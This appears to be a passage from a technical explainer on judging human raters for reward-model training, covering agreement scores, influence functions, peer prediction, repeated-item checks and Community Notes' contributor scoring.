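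The condition fails when careful raters notice something the model misses. Their labels then contain information about the true answer that the model's probabilities don't include, so their scores are too low. No rater can score higher than a calibrated model's own accuracy, because the highest possible score comes from choosing the model's favored response every time. RE-PO avoids this limit by treating the label itself as evidence, but it assumes that each rater is equally reliable on every pair.

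The second row of the table is probably the most common case, because a reward model trained on raters' choices learns how often people choose a response. Some researchers want this, so that systems can reflect real differences of opinion. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), for example, proposes a set of reward functions that together reproduce the spread of human judgements. But when a reward model is used to judge raters on questions with right answers, reproducing that spread preserves the majority's bias.

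The last row is an ideal. In the example, the longer response is better on every ordinary item and worse on every length-biased one, so a model that could separate the two kinds perfectly could also pick the better response every time. The partial clue is more realistic and is just enough to rank the careful raters first. Measuring the model's accuracy on one kind of item to within ten percentage points (two standard errors) takes at most 100 gold items. All the raters share these items, so with hundreds of raters this can be cheaper than gold items for each rater.

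Published tests of calibration provide little evidence on this so far. Thies and colleagues measured it for reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where the model picks the best of four responses. Models with better calibration also tended to be more accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and for recognizing off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. A good overall figure therefore doesn't guarantee reliable probabilities on the kind of item where raters share a bias.

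### Finding bias with a small trusted set

Gold labels can help to judge raters who have never seen a gold item. Min and colleagues do this with influence functions, which estimate how the reward model's loss on a trusted set of comparisons would change if one training label counted slightly more:

influence of a label = −(gradient of the trusted-set loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the label's loss)

A gradient gives the direction of parameter change that raises a loss fastest. The Hessian, H, describes how the training loss curves, and its inverse converts the gradient of the loss on the label into an approximate change in the parameters. A positive influence means the label makes the model worse on the trusted comparisons. An agreement score can't detect when a label that contradicts the model has a helpful influence.

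Computing H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for a language model, so Min and colleagues approximate it. They also compress each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 labels, the compression took about 11 hours and the influence calculation another minute and a half.

The test used 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. One version had 6.56 percent of its labels flipped to favor longer responses, and another had 4.17 percent flipped to favor sycophantic ones, which flatter the user or agree too readily. Influence scores ranked a flipped label above an unflipped one 80 percent of the time for length and 71 percent for sycophancy. Other scoring methods, including the reward model's own uncertainty, did so about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The method also caught more flipped labels than GPT-4o did at the same rate of false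 alarms.

Much of this success came from choosing a trusted set that targeted the bias, so a developer has to suspect a bias before building a set to find it. To find length bias, Min and colleagues used 2,629 comparisons in which the better response was also concise. A general validation set worked less well, and one from a different dataset reduced the 80 percent to 62 percent. Size mattered less, and as few as 50 comparisons could detect the bias.

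Scoring against a targeted set can also penalize good labels. In Anthropic's original data, 47 of the 100 labels that the method flagged were wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones, but reviewers considered 38 of the flagged labels correct and called the other 15 ties. If every trusted comparison favors the shorter response, a rater who rightly prefers a longer one may look harmful. Using influence to choose labels for review is safer than using it to reduce a rater's weight automatically.

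Min and colleagues also tried using trusted labels to improve a rater's judgement, though only in simulation. An expert and a non-expert judged responses on correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weighted these qualities differently. The expert labeled 432 comparisons and the non-expert 8,218. After the researchers used the influence scores to adjust the non-expert's weights, agreement with the expert rose by 15.8 percent, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 percent. Both raters saw the same quality scores and differed only in their weights, so the test doesn't cover a rater who fails to notice an error.

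### When agreement rises and gold accuracy does not

A developer who can't afford gold items for every rater can still use a small set to monitor the whole system. In each round, the developer records the raters' weighted agreement with the model and their weighted gold accuracy. If the raters and the model are both improving, the two measures should rise together. If agreement rises while gold accuracy stays flat or falls, that is a sign that the weights are moving toward raters who share the model's mistakes.

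In the ten-round example with the model as reference, this gap is easy to see:

| Weighted average over the raters | Start | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Gold accuracy | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Gap | 0.08 | 0.25 |

A developer who saw only the first row might conclude that the raters were getting better.

The trend in the gap between agreement and accuracy is more informative than its size in a single round, because independent errors alone can produce a gap. The gold set also has to be large enough to show whether accuracy is changing. Distinguishing a model accuracy of 0.70 from one of 0.80 takes about 150 fresh gold items in each round, so a developer with 30 could easily miss a real improvement or see one that isn't there.

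The developer should use different gold items for this alarm than for setting the weights. Some raters who do well on a set of gold items are merely lucky, so if the developer gives them more weight as a result, the weighted accuracy on those same items will look too high. If the alarm goes off, the developer should stop using agreement with the model to update the weights, return to equal weights or the last weights that gold accuracy supported, and have experts examine the comparisons on which low-weight raters disagree with the model.

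## Raters who copy the model, and raters who rightly disagree with it

Raters can improve their agreement scores without judging any better by guessing what the model will choose. A low score may mean that the rater is careless, has caught a mistake in the model, or has a taste that most other raters don't share.

### The best report is a forecast of the reference

Under squared error, a rater does best by reporting what they expect the reference to be. This rewards honesty only if the rater's forecast of the reference matches their honest judgement. Hao and Duan assume that it does. In their model, a rater who gives the first response a 0.7 probability of being better also believes that customers will prefer it with probability 0.7. A rater who thought customers had poor taste would get more weight by reporting the customers' taste instead of their own judgement.

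The problem isn't limited to reward models. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen) addresses the case where only other people's reports are available. Its method estimates how often the reference is wrong and corrects the score for those errors.

When raters are scored against the model, reporting their honest judgment can lower their score. Suppose a rater thinks the longer response has only a 0.2 probability of being better, but has noticed that the model chooses longer responses 90 percent of the time. The expected squared error is 0.58 if the rater reports 0.2 and 0.09 if they report 0.9. In the five-rater example, a careful rater who copies the model raises their agreement score from 0.66 to 1.00 while their accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.70. If both careful raters do this, all five agree on every item, and the labels no longer show that the model is wrong on 30 percent of the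 items.

A rater with a lot of weight also has the leverage to move the model toward their own report. Suppose the model is a weighted average of the reports, the rater reports 0.9 and the others average 0.3. The rater's squared error is 0.23 with a fifth of the weight but only 0.09 with half, because the model has then moved up to 0.6. Matching the others would still be safest, but a heavily weighted rater can push their own view with little penalty.

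Raters who come back every round have another reason to mislead the system. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) considers a buyer of labels who learns from the workers' reports how much to pay them. Workers can submit worse labels for a while to convince the buyer that good work requires higher pay. The paper proposes dividing the workers into groups and setting each worker's reward using only data from outside that worker's group.

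### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for questions whose answers nobody can check. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the first one in 2005. It pays a person according to how well their report predicts a randomly chosen peer's report, as *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) explains.

Suppose responses A and B are equally likely to be better, and each rater is right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. A rater who thinks A is better should expect a peer to say A 68 percent of the time. The mechanism is given these figures, so it converts the report "A" into a 68 percent forecast that the peer will say A. It then scores the rater by the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast assigned to the peer's actual report. The expected score is −0.63 for an honest rater and −0.90 for one who reports the opposite.

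Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own report. Always saying A is another equilibrium. If everyone does it, each person scores −0.39, which is higher than the score for honesty, and nobody has to read the responses.

Liu and Chen (2017), in *Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction*, replace the peer with a classifier. Their method works as follows:

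1. Each item goes to one worker, and a small random selection goes to a second worker as well.
2. The rate at which the two workers match, together with the overall share of each label, gives an estimate of how often workers err on each kind of answer.
3. For each worker, a classifier learns from everyone else's labels, with a loss function that corrects for the estimated error rates.
4. The worker's pay depends on how their label compares with the classifier's prediction.

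In the simplest version, the worker receives a fixed payment for each label that matches the classifier's answer. This is an agreement score with a held-out reference, so Liu and Chen's result shows when such a score can reward honesty. It can do so because workers who know only what they observed have no better guide to the classifier's answer than their own observation.

The conditions are fairly demanding. Everyone else must report honestly, and there must be enough labels. Workers must err independently and at the same rates, and their errors must depend only on the right answer. Their error rates on the two answers must add up to less than 1. The best available classifier must be better than chance overall and no worse than chance on either answer. The developer must also know how often each answer is right.

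These conditions don't seem quite enough. Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 90 percent of questions, workers are right 70 percent of the time and the classifier is always right. A worker who observes "no" should still expect the classifier to output "yes" with probability 0.79, so answering "yes" pays better. Pairwise comparisons in random order avoid this problem because both answers are equally common. But Liu and Chen's procedure for detecting that everyone has reversed their answers works only if one answer is more common, so with random order the developer can't tell a ranking from its reverse, as in *am-ELO* and TriTrust-PBRL.

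### What a known base rate can add

The developer can make one answer correct more often than the other by recording labels as "longer" or "shorter" instead of "first" or "second". Suppose a large pool has three biased raters for every two careful ones, and gold items have shown that the longer response is better in 70 percent of comparisons. About 4 percent of labels are wrong when the longer response is better, and 64 percent are wrong when the shorter one is. Liu and Chen's equations recover both error rates from the labels.

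If the classifier can tell ordinary items from length-biased ones, the corrected loss leads it to choose the shorter response wherever more than 20 percent of labels favor that response. On length-biased items, 36 percent of labels do, so the classifier gets those items right even though most of their labels are wrong. The careful raters then score 0.90 and the biased raters score 0.70.

No other method in the example has done this well without gold items for each rater. The base rate doesn't need to be precise, since a developer who believed it was 60 or 80 percent would get the same verdicts. But the developer has to guess that the errors depend on length. If the labels were recorded as "first" and "second", the same method would learn the majority's bias, because a rater's chance of error would then depend on length as well as on the right answer.

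How labels are recorded also affects which dishonest equilibria survive. Liu and Chen prove that it is not an equilibrium for all workers to give the same fixed answer, to reverse their answers, or to answer at random with unequal probabilities. If everyone's answers look unrelated to the truth, the mechanism penalizes agreement with a random colleague, so a worker gains by deviating from the shared strategy. The proof doesn't exclude an equilibrium in which everyone answers by flipping a fair coin.

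It also covers only workers who decide what to report from the answer they observed. Raters could instead agree to choose the longer response every time. If the labels were "first" and "second", every pair of raters would match and the labels would split evenly, so the mechanism would estimate an error rate of zero. If the labels were "longer" and "shorter", every rater would always give the same answer, which the mechanism does rule out. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes this wider problem as one of "cheap" signals. For instance, essay graders could coordinate on the grammar and ignore whether the content is correct.

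### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater may copy a chatbot's answer about which response is better just to save time, without trying to game the score. Kim and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes, so the chatbot's errors can resemble the reward model's.

Suppose a careful rater in the five-rater example starts copying a chatbot that is right on 80 percent of items, and that the reward model makes all of the chatbot's mistakes plus some of its own. The rater's accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.80, while their agreement with the reward model rises from 0.66 to 0.90. A held-out model doesn't help, because the resemblance comes from the chatbot, not from the rater's labels in the training data.

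A developer can quickly test raters with gold items that the reward model gets wrong. A rater who is right on 90 percent of such items will get at least three out of five right about 99 percent of the time. A rater who copies the reward model will get none right, but so will an honest rater who shares its bias. The test therefore identifies labels that can't correct the model, but to find out why they can't, the developer would have to look at something other than the labels, such as how quickly the rater answers or whether they can explain a choice.

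### Dissent without error

Low agreement can also reflect a difference in taste. Suppose 80 percent of raters like brief answers and 20 percent like detailed ones. The two groups agree on 60 percent of comparisons, and nobody makes a mistake. A model that learns the majority's taste agrees with the majority every time and with the minority 60 percent of the time. If the developer updates the raters' weights by squared error, with α at 0.5, the minority's share of the weight falls from 20 percent to less than 3 percent in ten rounds.

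Marking raters down for preferring detailed answers is a mistake if the raters represent the public, but it is reasonable if the company has instructed them to favor brief ones.

The effect of a filter therefore depends on whom it removes. Ghafouri and colleagues examined this with a filter based on raters' own inconsistency, which doesn't involve a reward model. Their main data came from PluriHarms, in which about a hundred people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured

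inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores within a theme vary about as much as a random selection of their scores. A lower ratio means the rater's scores are easier to predict from the theme.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, so the filter mostly removed people who took a more lenient view of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated majority votes with five raters per prompt. Compared with drawing from all raters, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some of these changes may come from voting with small groups, but the difference in average scores is hard to explain that way.

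Age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency between raters, though with only 97 raters in that analysis, small effects could have gone unnoticed. The raters' ratios were spread along a continuous range, with no clear split between good and bad raters.

These results don't show that the stricter verdicts were better, because the prompts had no independent answers. The measure may also favor strictness. Someone who rates every prompt about self-harm as very harmful has a lower ratio than someone who separates requests for safety advice from requests for instructions, even if the second person is judging more carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would produce a better reward model.

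### Carelessness and how to recognize it

A simpler explanation is that inconsistent raters aren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues found some evidence for this in PRISM, another dataset they used, in which people scored chatbot responses. In 44 cases, someone had scored an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same polite reply to a greeting. Another gave scores of 47 and 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt.

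Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and answer clear items reliably, and that it varies with wording and subject. One PluriHarms rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language. The researchers classify 25 of the 44 PRISM cases as "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater had no real preference to report. But someone with no opinion about a greeting would produce the same scores as someone who clicks without reading, and the researchers assigned the categories by judgement. Carelessness probably explains a good part of these cases, though it explains differences that follow the wording less well.

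Repeated items are the cheapest way to find raters who guess. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They recommend placing at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and preferably showing the repeat in another session. In their example, repeating 5 percent of 10,000 labels adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. In the five-rater example, a careful rater would give the same answer on about 82 percent of repeats. Twenty repeats are usually enough to distinguish such a rater from one who guesses, but too few to rank two good raters.

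Giving a rater the same comparison twice checks them only against their own earlier answer, so an error in the reward model can't affect the result. But a rater can be consistently wrong, and one who follows the same chatbot both times may give the same answer twice. Reversing the order of the responses the second time catches raters who always choose the first one.

The table shows the results that several tests would give for different raters. The first three rows use the five-rater example, with guessing added, and the last row uses the example of brief and detailed answers.

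| Rater | Agreement with the model | Same answer on a repeat | Right where the model is wrong | Agreement with similar raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Copies the model or shares its bias | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Careful | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Has a minority taste | 0.60 | 1.00 | No right answer | 1.00 |

The careful rater and the minority rater have agreement scores only 6 points apart, and neither is far above the score for guessing. The other columns distinguish them. To fill in the last column, the developer can fit a separate model to each group of similar raters and test it on new raters from that group. If a rater disagrees with the main model but agrees with their group's model, their choices follow a pattern. That pattern could still be a shared mistake, so the developer has to find out what the raters are responding to.

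When raters give reasons, the developer can check them. If a rater writes "the shorter answer leaves out the side effects," the check may show that the model was wrong. Reasons can also reveal that raters understand a word such as "helpful" differently, which repeating items can't reveal. To find such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria and testing statistically whether an item works differently across groups. Written reasons take time, and raters can have a chatbot write them, so a developer might ask for them only when a consistent rater disagrees with the model.

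### Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, has scored its contributors against verdicts ("Helpful" or "Not Helpful") that their own ratings helped to decide. In the 2024 version of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, the formula is

rater helpfulness = (matching ratings − 10 × abusive notes rated helpful) / valid ratings

An "abusive note" here is one that other raters overwhelmingly identified as harassment or abuse. A contributor needs a score of at least 0.66, among other conditions, for their ratings to count in a second round that rescores the notes. Someone with 24 matches in 30 valid ratings scores 0.80 and passes. If they also rated one abusive note as helpful, their score would drop to 0.47, below the threshold.

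This score rewards people for predicting the verdict. *Community Notes by X*, an essay on the algorithm, calls this step the algorithm's "weirdest part" because it filters out people who predict the group's decision badly. Predicting well has also earned people privileges. Social Media Today reported in 2022 that new contributors had to earn the right to write notes by giving other people's notes ratings that matched the status those notes later reached.

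One of the system's two main safeguards stops contributors from copying a known result. A rating is valid for scoring only if the contributor made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and, usually, before the note first received a status. Contributors can still guess what others will say, and their own rating still counts toward the status, whether or not it is valid for scoring.

The other safeguard is that a simple majority can't decide. The algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings and looks for notes that people on both sides find helpful, as the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes. If a comparable rule applied to the five-rater example and identified the two camps correctly, most length-biased items would remain undecided, and the careful raters would lose no credit for dissenting on them. The rule would not filter out a bias that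 both camps share.

Available tests suggest these safeguards are only partly effective. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the algorithm on simulated notes and raters. It suppressed a substantial fraction of the helpful notes, and rater bias strongly affected the results. The researchers knew which notes were helpful because the data were simulated, but the problem on X could be larger or smaller if real raters behave differently from the simulated ones.

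Organized groups have also tried to change verdicts. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note unhelpful. The note had earned "Helpful" status about three hours after someone proposed it, and lost it after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the channel caused the change, but the investigators found at least twenty other such appeals from that channel and another.

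That note went back to "Needs More Ratings", a status that gives nobody credit. A campaign that pushed a note from "Helpful" to "Not Helpful" could do more harm. Under the 2024 rules, ratings become valid after such a reversal if people made them in the first 48 hours and before the reversal. The campaign participants' early ratings would then count as correct, and contributors who had rated the note helpful would lose credit for it.
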